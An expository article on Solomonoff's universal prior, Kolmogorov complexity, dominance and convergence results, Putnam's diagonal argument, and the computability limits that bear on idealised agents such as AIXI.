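# Solomonoff's universal prior and its importance for idealised agents such as AIXI

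## Background: prediction, priors and computability

Solomonoff's universal prior assigns probabilities to sequences of data before any of the data arrive. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) proposed it in the 1960s as a general method of prediction. It gives some probability to every pattern that a computer program can generate, and more to those that short programs generate. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, plans its actions with a prior of this kind. No real computer can compute either exactly. Researchers study them as ideals, hoping to learn what the best possible learner or agent would do in a world it knows nothing about.

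### Predicting a string of bits

In the basic prediction problem, a sequence of 0s and 1s arrives one bit at a time. After each bit, a predictor gives a probability for each possible next bit. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) defines a predictor as a function from finite binary strings to probability distributions over 0 and 1, so it must give a prediction for every possible past sequence.

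Many learning problems can be rewritten as sequence prediction, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. To classify a new item after seeing n labelled ones, for instance, one writes the items x and their labels c in a row, x₁c₁x₂c₂…xₙcₙxₙ₊₁, and predicts what comes next.

A hypothesis about where the bits come from is a probability measure, which is a function μ that gives the empty string probability 1 and splits the probability of every string x between its two continuations, so that μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). The probability it gives to the next bit being 1 after x is μ(1 | x) = μ(x1)/μ(x). The fair coin is the measure that gives every string of length t the probability 2^(−t), so the next bit always has probability 1/2 of being 1. A strict pattern such as 101010… is the measure that puts all its probability on that one sequence.

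Usually nobody knows which measure is the right one. The Bayesian approach is to write down a list of candidates, finite or countably infinite, and to give each candidate ν a weight w(ν) above zero, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The weighted sum ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)ν(x) is the mixture, and it makes the predictions. When data x come in, Bayes' rule replaces each weight by

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x).

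In words: multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescale so that the weights sum to 1. Take three hypotheses: the sequence is all 1s, it is a fair coin, or it alternates 1010…. Give them weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Suppose the first bit is a 1. The products are 1/4 × 1, 1/2 × 1/2 and 1/4 × 1, which all equal 1/4, and after rescaling each hypothesis has weight 1/3. If the 1s go on, the weights develop like this:

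| Data so far | All 1s | Fair coin | Alternating | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 111 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 9/10 |

The starting weights strongly affect how long the predictor takes to learn. If "all 1s" had started at 1/1000 and the coin at 998/1000, "all 1s" would have needed ten 1s in a row to draw level with the coin. If it had started at zero, no run of 1s would have helped. In the long run, though, the exact size of a positive weight stops mattering for prediction. Sterkenburg gives the general theorem that if the measure that generates the data is on the list with positive weight, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to those of that measure. The list therefore determines what the predictor can be relied on to learn.

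### The problem of the priors

Nothing so far determines which weights to start from. Most Bayesians accept that degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms and should change by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates how little follows from these two norms with the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Depending on which coherent prior she started with, her confidence that the next raven will be black may rise, stay the same or fall. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept the result and permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want a further rule, and the traditional candidate is the principle of indifference, which spreads belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

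Indifference cannot be applied to a countably infinite list of possibilities, because equal weights would all have to be zero. Where it can be applied, the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine 1,000 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. One can try to express ignorance by being indifferent over the number of black draws, from 0 to 1,000, or over the 2^1000 possible sequences of draws. After a hundred black balls in a row, indifference over the number gives a probability of 101/102 that the next ball is black, while indifference over sequences still gives 1/2. Giving every sequence equal weight amounts to assuming that the draws are flips of a fair coin, so earlier draws can never change the prediction for the next one.

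The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning make much the same point about learning algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with an algorithm that predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. There are eight possible three-day histories. An algorithm needs a prediction for each of seven possible records (the empty one, two after one day, four after two days), so there are 2^7 = 128 algorithms. For any one of them, each history produces a different pattern of right and wrong predictions, so the algorithm makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. This is true even of perverse algorithms that predict every run will end. If all eight histories are equally probable, each algorithm therefore has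 an expected error rate of 1/2.

David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute this because the average rests on a uniform distribution over histories. They see no reason to adopt that distribution, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, as the urn example suggests. They accept the more modest claim that no algorithm that takes only data as input is good everywhere, and that every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some patterns over others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from a formula that expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two vectors, both indexed by all the functions it might have to learn. A preference for one technique over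 another (cross-validation, say) must then correspond somehow to a bias towards some distribution over those functions, which is to say a prior.

Rathmanner and Hutter present learning with Solomonoff's universal prior as general, because it assumes only that the environment has some structure, without specifying which. They find it absurd to suppose that random data are as probable as structured data in the world we live in. Sterkenburg replies that computable structure is still an assumption, though a generous one, and that any learning method people can actually run will have further restrictive biases. Even if the data follow some computable pattern, the prior must still divide probability among infinitely many such patterns, and every division favours some over others. Solomonoff proposed dividing it according to program length.

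### Machines, programs and their length

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can produce the output of any other Turing machine when given a coded description of that machine and its input. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be a universal machine, and the coded description would be its program.

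Since every program is a finite string of bits, there are only countably many of them. That is what makes a Bayesian mixture over all computable hypotheses possible in the first place. Programs also have a length, and length gives a measure of simplicity. Fix one universal machine U, the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

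K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of a thousand 9s with a string of a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program that prints the random digits has to contain them, because they have no description much shorter than themselves. Most strings are like the random digits. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

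The definition extends from strings to hypotheses. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the hypothesis ν, and 2^(−K(ν)) is the weight that usually goes with it. A hypothesis with a ten-bit program gets 1/1024, and one with a twenty-bit program about one millionth. (For these weights to add up to at most 1, no valid program may be the beginning of another. The technical definition of K includes this condition.)

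All of this is relative to U. A pattern that takes a short program in one language may take a long one in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, c bits long, that runs U's programs on V. Putting it in front of the shortest U-program for x gives a V-program for x that is c bits longer. Another interpreter does the same in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long x is.

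How reassuring this is depends on the size of the constant. Suppose the interpreters take 2,000 bits. For a string with a complexity of a million bits, switching machines changes the complexity by at most 0.2 per cent. For a hypothesis with a fifty-bit program, the change can be up to forty times the program's length, and a gap of 2,000 bits changes the hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^2000. Sterkenburg points out that the complexities per bit converge on longer and longer strings if the two machines are fixed first, but that the difference can be arbitrarily large if the machines are chosen after the string. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, some universal machine gives it complexity 1. They regard this as a nuisance confined to contrived machines that have the string built in, though they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural machine.

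### Three levels of computability

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can output K(x) for every string x. If one could, another program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a billion bits. But this second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a billion, which is a contradiction. Trying all short programs to see which of them print x doesn't work, because some programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general test can identify them. K can still be approximated from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far.

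*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places the universal prior and its variants on a scale of partial computability. Three levels of this scale matter most here.

A function from strings to real numbers is computable if a program can return its value to any requested precision. For example, the fair-coin measure is computable because a program can count the length t of the string and return 2^(−t).

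A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce, for any input, an endless series of estimates that never decrease and that converge to the function's value. Each estimate is a lower bound, but there may be no way to compute how far it is from the value. Solomonoff's prior M is lower semicomputable. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine, fed with random bits, prints something that begins with x. To approximate it, one runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length) to the total each time another one has printed x. A program that hasn't printed x after a trillion steps might still print it later, so the total may always jump again.

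A function is limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to its value, even if they rise and fall along the way. The predictions from M are an example. The probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of the numerator and denominator increase at different rates. The estimated fraction tends to rise when the estimate of M(x1) increases, and falls when only the estimate of M(x) increases. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any point to give its current answer. That answer will be close to the true value if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. An ordinary machine can't even approximate functions beyond this level, so Leike and Hutter require any ideal model of learning to be at least limit-computable.

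### From Solomonoff to AIXI

Solomonoff, who had studied under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, circulated his idea in a 1960 report and published it in full in 1964 in a two-part article, "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference". The article contained several models of prediction and was not fully rigorous. Andrei Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin a few years later independently arrived at the same notion of complexity. It was named after Kolmogorov, although he acknowledged that Solomonoff had been first. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, gave the universal prior its modern mathematical form. Around 2000 Hutter combined it with decision theory to create AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe Solomonoff's theory of learning as the basis of AIXI, which, like the theory, is incomputable.

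Rathmanner and Hutter write that Solomonoff's work lets one argue that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference "is solved", and that adding decision theory yields a theory of intelligence. The universal prior combines a class of hypotheses (roughly, everything computable), a set of weights on them, and a reference machine that fixes those weights. The convergence theorem for mixtures uses only the class and the fact that every weight is positive. An agent that has to act may need more, since it can do itself lasting harm while it is still learning. Does a theory of rational agents need all of Solomonoff's prior, or only part of it?

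## Solomonoff's prior and why it dominates computable priors

Solomonoff's prior M comes from feeding random bits to a universal machine. M favours patterns with short programs because they appear in the output far more often than patterns that need long programs.

### Random programs

Solomonoff's prior M is defined using a monotone Turing machine, which reads an input tape of 0s and 1s from left to right, writes its output from left to right, and can never erase what it has written. The reference machine is a universal machine of this kind. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x when a fair coin flip determines each bit of its input tape.

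Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, write this probability as a sum over minimal programs. A program p is minimal for x if the machine has read exactly the bits of p at the moment it writes the last bit of x. A random tape begins with a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so the sum counts no tape twice:

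M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all minimal programs p for x.

A toy monotone machine that is far from universal shows how the sum works. The first one or two bits on its tape determine everything it does.

| Tape begins with | What the machine does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | prints 0s forever | 1/2 |
| 10 | copies the rest of the tape to the output | 1/4 |
| 11 | prints a single 1, then nothing more | 1/4 |

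The output begins with 0 if the tape begins with 0 or 100, which has probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. It begins with 1 if the tape begins with 101 or 11, which has probability 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8. These probabilities add up to 1. But the output begins with 10 only if the tape begins with 1010, and with 11 only if the tape begins with 1011. Each has probability 1/16, so the two continuations of the string 1 have a total probability of 1/8, which is 1/4 less than the probability of the string itself. The missing 1/4 is the probability that the machine prints 1 and then stalls.

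A function that can lose probability in this way is a semimeasure. It satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), where a measure requires equality, and assigns the empty string a value of at most 1.

Machines that stall are hard to exclude because no program can list all the machines that keep printing and no others. Sterkenburg explains why using functions on the natural numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, … that give an answer for every input. Then the function g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. If the list may include functions that sometimes give no answer, the contradiction disappears, because fᵢ(i) may not exist. Similarly, a program can list all monotone machines if it includes those that stall, and the semimeasures they produce from random input are exactly the lower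 semicomputable ones. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (2013), Solomonoff mixed proper measures, and Levin introduced semimeasures so that the mixture would be lower semicomputable too.

Writers disagree about what the lost probability means. In the forum post *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang interprets it as the chance that the sequence, or the universe that produces it, ends. Sterkenburg finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that a binary sequence can encode any learning problem, since such a sequence could also encode the end of the universe. He regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity.

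### The same prior as a mixture

Grouping the toy machine's probabilities by what the machine does turns the random-program definition into a Bayesian mixture. The mixture is 1/2 times the measure that puts all its probability on 000…, plus 1/4 times the fair-coin measure, plus 1/4 times the semimeasure for printing a 1 and stopping.

A universal machine reads a code for some machine T from the start of its input, then runs T on the random bits that follow. If the code is ℓ bits long, T's semimeasure gets weight 2^(−ℓ) in the total. A semimeasure with several codes gets the sum of their weights.

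The second standard definition starts from the mixture and uses Kolmogorov complexity for the weights:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) treat this as another possible definition of M. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor that is the same for every string.

The priors that universal monotone machines produce from random bits are exactly the mixtures over the lower semicomputable semimeasures with computable positive weights. Choosing a reference machine is therefore equivalent to choosing weights. Sterkenburg calls this correspondence a representation theorem and credits it to Wood, Sunehag and Hutter and to his own earlier work.

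The coin need not be fair. Filling the tape with flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, or with bits from any other computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, produces the same collection. The theorem excludes machines whose codes would have zero probability under the chosen measure. The collection doesn't contain every dominant prior, however. Lattimore and Hutter note that some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate the whole class without being mixtures of this kind.

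### One inequality

M dominates a hypothesis ν if there is a constant c above zero such that M(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for every finite string x. With the mixture definition the proof takes one line:

M(x) = Σ w(ν′) ν′(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x).

The sum has no negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them, and the dominance inequality holds with c = w(ν). Every computable measure is in the class, so M dominates every computable measure. In the version with random programs, the tape begins with T's code with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the universal machine then behaves exactly like T.

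This inequality limits how much worse M can predict than ν. Measure each prediction by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that came. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/4 costs two. The probability a predictor gives to a whole string is the product of its successive predictions, so the losses add up to −log₂ of that probability. M's regret compared with ν is then

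−log₂ M(x) − (−log₂ ν(x)) = log₂ (ν(x)/M(x)) ≤ −log₂ w(ν).

With the weight 2^(−K(ν)), the regret relative to ν is at most K(ν) bits. This bound holds for data of any length and from any source, even if the hypothesis ν is false.

The three-hypothesis example from the previous section illustrates the bound. The hypothesis "all 1s" started with weight 1/4, so the mixture's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. On a run of 1s, the mixture gave the first four bits probabilities of 3/4, 1/2, 5/6 and 9/10. The corresponding losses are 0.42, 1, 0.26 and 0.15 bits, about 1.83 in total, while "all 1s" loses nothing. If the run continues, the mixture's total loss approaches 2 bits but never reaches it.

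### From regret to squared error

Solomonoff's best-known bound compares M's predictions with the true probabilities, so it assumes that the data come from a computable measure μ. At each step, M and μ each give a probability that the next bit is 1. The bound limits the expected sum of the squared differences between these probabilities over the whole infinite sequence.

Lang's post traces the proof. The squared difference at any step is at most half the expected extra log loss at that step, measured with natural logarithms. (This expected extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of M's prediction from μ's.) The expected extra losses of the separate steps add up to the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) for the whole string so far. By dominance, that logarithm is never more than ln(1/w(μ)). Hence

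Σ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w(μ)) = (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where the last step uses the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Under the random-program definition, there is an additional constant.

Suppose μ has a 20-bit program. On a less convenient reference machine that needs a 100-bit translator to run this program, K(μ) is at most 120 bits.

| Upper bound | K(μ) = 20 | K(μ) = 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss regret | 20 bits | 120 bits |
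| Expected total squared error | about 6.9 | about 41.6 |
| Expected number of predictions off by 0.1 or more | about 693 | about 4,159 |

The last row follows from the one above it, since each such prediction adds at least 0.01 to the total. The difference between the columns might not matter to someone with a million bits of data, and someone with only five hundred bits would learn little from either number in the last row.

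Because the total is finite in both cases, the errors shrink to zero with probability one. Hutter and Muchnik also show that the total error rarely goes far above the bound on its expected value. They measure error with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two predictors' probabilities. The expected sum of this distance over all steps is at most ln(1/w(μ)), or about 13.9 in the 20-bit case. The chance that the sum exceeds this bound by c or more is at most e^(−c/2), so the chance of exceeding it by 20 or more is below one in twenty thousand.

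None of this determines when the errors come. A short program can print a billion 0s and then switch to 1s, but just before the switch M still gives another 0 a high probability. Hutter and Muchnik calculate that after n − 1 zeros, M gives a 1 at position n a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. A switch at a round number, which has a short description, is therefore more probable than one at an arbitrary number of the same size.

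The squared-error bound also doesn't prevent M from overestimating the probability of rare events by a growing factor. In one of Hutter and Muchnik's examples, the source produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), and has about a 45 per cent chance of never producing one. If it never does, M's probability for a 1 and the true probability both go to zero, so the squared error does too. But the ratio of M's probability to the true probability grows at least in proportion to n. For the bits that do occur, this ratio tends to 1 with probability one.

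### Rivals that do better, and rivals that dominate equally

Dominance limits M's loss to at most K(ν) bits more than that of a computable predictor ν. M can still do worse than ν, and often does, even though "dominates" ordinarily means "beats". On a run of 1s, for example, a predictor that gives every 1 a probability of 1 has no loss, while M has some because it also gives weight to the alternatives. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. If ν has a complexity of 2,000 bits and there are only 1,000 bits of data, flipping a coin loses only 1,000 bits, so a guarantee that M loses at most 2,000 bits more than ν is worthless.

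Sterkenburg points out that M may fail to converge to the right predictions on a sequence even when some predictor in the class does. For any two universal priors of the kind his theorem describes, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other, although each prior dominates the other. Dominance in both directions keeps the ratio M(x)/M′(x) between two fixed bounds, but the ratio can keep rising and falling between them forever. Whenever it changes appreciably from one bit to the next, the two priors have given that bit appreciably different probabilities.

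Other priors are dominant too. The proof only required the weight of ν to be positive, so any positive weights on the same class produce dominance, even if they do not favour short programs. An equal mixture of M and any hypothesis in the class also dominates everything that M does. Lattimore and Hutter observe that any two universal lower semicomputable semimeasures agree within a constant factor on all strings. The dominance properties of these priors differ only in the constants, but in the example above, a difference of 100 bits in K(μ) multiplied the squared-error bound by six.

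### The largest weights

The case for the weights 2^(−K(ν)) rests on those constants. A program can generate the hypotheses as a list ν₁, ν₂, …, and K(νᵢ) is the complexity of the index i. A simple alternative is to give hypothesis i the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), since these weights add up to 1. Hypothesis number 2^1000 then has a weight of about 2^(−2000) and a regret bound of about 2,000 bits. But 2^1000 has a very short description, so on any ordinary reference machine its complexity, and therefore the regret bound under 2^(−K(ν)), is a tiny fraction of 2,000 bits.

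Could some other weighting beat 2^(−K) by as much on other hypotheses? Lang gives an argument that it can't, which he learned from Cole Wyeth. Let v be any lower semicomputable weighting that adds up to at most 1, and let K(v) be the complexity of v's place in a list of all such weightings. Mix all the weightings on the list, giving each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity. The mixture is itself a lower semicomputable weighting. By a result known as the coding theorem, no such weighting exceeds 2^(−K(i)) by more than a constant factor. Since v is one of the terms in the mixture, there is a constant c above zero such that

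2^(−K(i)) ≥ c · 2^(−K(v)) · v(i), for every i.

The dominance argument applies to weights as well as strings. Switching from weights v to the complexity weights raises the regret bound for any hypothesis by at most K(v) bits, plus a constant. The weighting 1/(i(i + 1)) has a short program, so the possible loss is small, while the gain on hypothesis number 2^1000 is very large. Lang adds that computable weights cannot have this property, so no program can calculate the best weights exactly.

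"Best" here means best up to a constant, within one class of weightings. Lang prefers to weight a hypothesis by the probability that a random tape begins with one of its codes. His weights match the random-program definition of M exactly, but they probably aren't lower semicomputable, because there seems to be no way to test whether two codes give the same hypothesis. They also depend more heavily on the reference machine. Wyeth constructed a second universal machine on which small weights become so much smaller that the two sets of weights don't agree to within any constant factor.

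Even so, the mixture with Lang's weights and the mixture with complexity weights agree up to a constant factor on every string. This is because M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure and so belongs to its own class of hypotheses. Any mixture that gives every member of the class a positive weight includes M as a term and therefore dominates it. If the mixture is lower semicomputable, M also dominates the mixture. Lang concludes that the complexity weights are ultimately arbitrary, since one could have chosen very different ones without much harm. He is right as far as dominance alone is concerned. The maximality argument supports the complexity weights only for someone who cares about the size of the bound.

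### Sources without a program

Neither bound gives any guarantee if no finite program computes the source. This is the case for almost all biased coins, because no program can compute the digits of their probability of heads. Troiani and Murfet show how dominance helps with these coins too.

A Bayesian who doesn't know the bias might spread a uniform prior over all values between 0.1 and 0.9. Her predictions are computable, even though most of the biases she considers are not. Troiani and Murfet describe a single machine that imitates her. It draws a bias at random from her prior, specifying it more finely as the data get longer, and prints random bits using its current approximation. They prove that the probability this machine gives any string is within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of the probability she gives it. Because M dominates the machine, M's total loss is at most hers plus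 the length of the machine's code plus about 2.4 bits.

Her loss compared with someone who knew the true bias grows slowly, by about half a bit each time the amount of data doubles. After a million flips, it is about ten bits. M's loss exceeds hers by at most a constant, so it also grows no faster than this, and the loss per flip tends to zero whether or not the true bias is computable. The theorem covers many models with continuous parameters, as long as their probabilities vary smoothly and stay above some positive minimum. In well-behaved models, the coefficient ½ becomes half the number of parameters. For more complicated models, Troiani and Murfet replace it with the learning coefficient, a geometric quantity that acts as an effective parameter count.

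### Sequences on which the predictions never settle

Convergence with probability one allows M to fail on some sequences, as long as those sequences together have probability zero. A sequence on which M fails could still look typical of the source, because even in coin flipping every individual infinite sequence has probability zero. Convergence with probability one therefore doesn't settle whether M converges on every sequence that looks typical.

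The usual way to make this precise is Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every effective statistical test of whether it came from μ, such as the law of large numbers. Levin found an equivalent definition in terms of M: there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for every initial segment x of the sequence. This means that coding x with M saves at most a fixed number of bits over coding it with μ. The set of random sequences has μ-probability one.

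Hutter and Muchnik construct a universal prior whose predictions do not converge on every random sequence. Convergence on all random sequences had seemed natural because M itself can define randomness, and a textbook had stated it as fact. *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (Hutter, 2003) asked whether the textbook was right, and Hutter and Muchnik report that two published proofs of the claim were erroneous.

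Their counterexample uses a sequence α that is random for the fair coin. They build α one bit at a time from any universal prior M. The nth bit is 0 if M assigns a probability of at most 2^(−n) to the string so far followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. This keeps M's probability for the first n bits of α at or below 2^(−n), their probability under the fair coin, so α meets Levin's definition with c = 1.

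Hutter and Muchnik order all sequences as in a dictionary, with 0 before 1, and define a semimeasure ν that agrees with the fair coin on everything before α and gives zero to everything after it. A program can approximate ν from below because it can approach α from the left, even without a bound on the remaining distance. Wherever α continues with a 0, the alternative continuation with a 1 comes after α, so ν gives the 0 a probability of 1. A mixture of eight parts ν and one part M is again a universal prior. At a share of positions that does not shrink to zero, this mixture gives the next bit of α a probability of at least 2/3, although the correct probability is 1/2.

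This left open whether a better choice of universal prior would avoid the failure. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no universal mixture avoids it. Each mixture has its own random sequence α, constructed as above, on which its predictions don't converge. At infinitely many points on α, the probabilities that the mixture gives to 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. A harder proof shows that even the probability of the bit that actually comes next doesn't converge to 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter remark that if one mixture had converged on all random sequences, that might have been a reason to prefer it. They leave open the case of universal priors that aren't mixtures. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends Hutter and Muchnik's result, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's two results, from the fair coin to other computable measures that satisfy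 a boundedness condition.

These failures are mild in practice. A source produces one of these sequences with probability zero, and computing α would require solving the halting problem. Lattimore and Hutter cite Kenshi Miyabe's result that every universal prior converges on sequences that remain random even for tests that can solve the halting problem. The regret bound also holds on α, so the prior's loss there exceeds the fair coin's by at most a constant.

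In theory, a smaller class of hypotheses does better. Hutter and Muchnik construct a lower semicomputable mixture W whose predictions converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable measure. W contains only measures, and semimeasures that behave like measures up to some length and give zero to all longer strings. It doesn't dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures, but by the one-line proof it dominates every computable measure. Its drawback is its speed of convergence, which is unknown according to Lattimore and Hutter, and the construction relies on weights that fall off steeply. In a related mixture that Hutter and Muchnik use as an intermediate step, hypothesis i has weight i^(−6) · 2^(−i). For hypothesis 1,000, that weight allows a regret of about 1,060 bits, whereas complexity weights would allow about 20 bits plus a constant.

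## A simpler mixture, and what computability forbids

A mixture dominates every hypothesis to which it gives a positive weight, so a simpler prior than M can also dominate every computable measure by mixing only those measures and leaving out the other semimeasures.

### Mixing only the computable measures

The computable measures are countable, so one can put them in a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … and give the i-th one a weight of 2^(−i):

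C(x) = Σ 2^(−i) μᵢ(x).

The mixture C has log-loss regret of at most i bits relative to μᵢ on any data. If μᵢ generates the data, C's predictions converge to those of μᵢ with probability 1. C is also a proper measure, so there is no missing probability to interpret.

Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff's 1964 article already contained this mixture, along with the remark that it is not computable. A list of all computable measures exists, but no program can print it, for the same reason that no program can list all the computable functions that always give an answer.

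C is enough for learning from any computable source. Sterkenburg also finds C's assumption about the data more natural, since M's class includes sources that may stop at some point. The usual argument for M's larger class is that M comes closer than C to being computable.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. He was arguing against Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam set two conditions for such a definition. If the data follow a computable pattern, the probability of the next instance must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. The definition must also be computable in at least a weak sense, since otherwise no one could follow it as a method.

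The proof uses the predictor itself to construct a sequence on which it fails:

1. Compute the predictor's probability that the first bit is 1.
2. If this is more than 1/2, make the first bit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Give the predictor the sequence so far, choose the next bit in the same way, and continue forever.

This recipe is a program that calls the predictor as a subroutine, so if the predictor is computable, the sequence is too. The predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that contains the recipe loses nothing. If the program can only approximate the probabilities, it can pick a bit with a probability below 0.6, say, and the argument still works.

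After k ones in t bits, Laplace's rule gives probability (k + 1)/(t + 2) that the next bit is a 1. The urn example used this rule to get 101/102.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 under Laplace's rule | Bit that the recipe chooses |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

Laplace's rule is defeated by the simple alternating sequence 101010…. We can repair the predictor by mixing it half and half with the hypothesis that the sequence is 101010…. The recipe for constructing a defeating sequence then produces 01101010…, and every further repair leads to another sequence that defeats the repaired predictor.

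Carnap rejected the first condition. He would consider only laws "of finite span", in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of observations just before it. Putnam's example of a law outside this class was that the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam thought existing scientific methods could establish it, and that any adequate reconstruction of those methods therefore had to be able to do so too.

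Putnam also believed that the hypothetico-deductive method satisfies both conditions. A scientist who uses it accepts the first proposed hypothesis that agrees with all the data so far. If someone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the scientist will eventually accept it and never give it up. Sterkenburg's earlier paper, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, builds on work by the philosopher Kevin Kelly and colleagues to argue that the comparison is unfair. The scientist's rules are computable only because her hypotheses come from outside. No program can supply all the computable hypotheses and no others, and a Bayesian with access to the same outside supply could learn just as much. The two conditions therefore conflict for every method of prediction, Bayesian or not.

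Leike and Hutter use the recipe to show that M is not computable. If M were computable, the recipe would produce a computable sequence whose first t bits have probability at most 2^(−t) under M. But M would include that sequence as a hypothesis with some positive weight w, so by dominance the probability could never fall below w. If w is 2^(−50), the contradiction comes at bit 51. The same argument applies to C and any other prior that dominates every computable measure.

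### A class that contains its own dominant member

C and M are both uncomputable, but only M belongs to the class it mixes. C dominates every computable measure, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be one of them. M dominates every member of Levin's class of lower semicomputable semimeasures and is itself a member. Sterkenburg sees this as the main reason for introducing semimeasures.

Every lower semicomputable measure is also computable, as Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), so weakening "computable" to "lower semicomputable" while keeping proper measures would add nothing to the class. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so once a program's lower bounds add up to 0.999, none of them can be more than 0.001 too low. With a semimeasure the true total is unknown, so the sum of the bounds doesn't show how close they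 are. A class that goes beyond the computable measures but remains lower semicomputable therefore has to include semimeasures whose probabilities add up to less than 1.

M's predictions are still not lower semicomputable. Dividing one lower bound by another gives estimates that rise and fall. Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that no other method gives rising lower bounds either. Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof, close to the original version of Putnam's argument.

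Suppose some program could produce rising lower bounds on M's predictions. We could run it in parallel on the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on, until it found one after which the probability of another 1 is above 1/2. The search must succeed, because M learns the sequence of all 1s. We would write down that string, followed by a 0. We would then search in the same way for a number of further 1s after which M again gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, write those 1s and another 0, and repeat this forever.

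Each search must end, so the whole sequence is computable. But M assigned a probability above 1/2 to a 1 at each of the infinitely many places where a 0 comes. M would therefore never converge on this sequence, although it converges on every computable sequence, so the supposed program can't exist. Lower bounds would have been enough for the construction, which only has to confirm that a probability is above 1/2.

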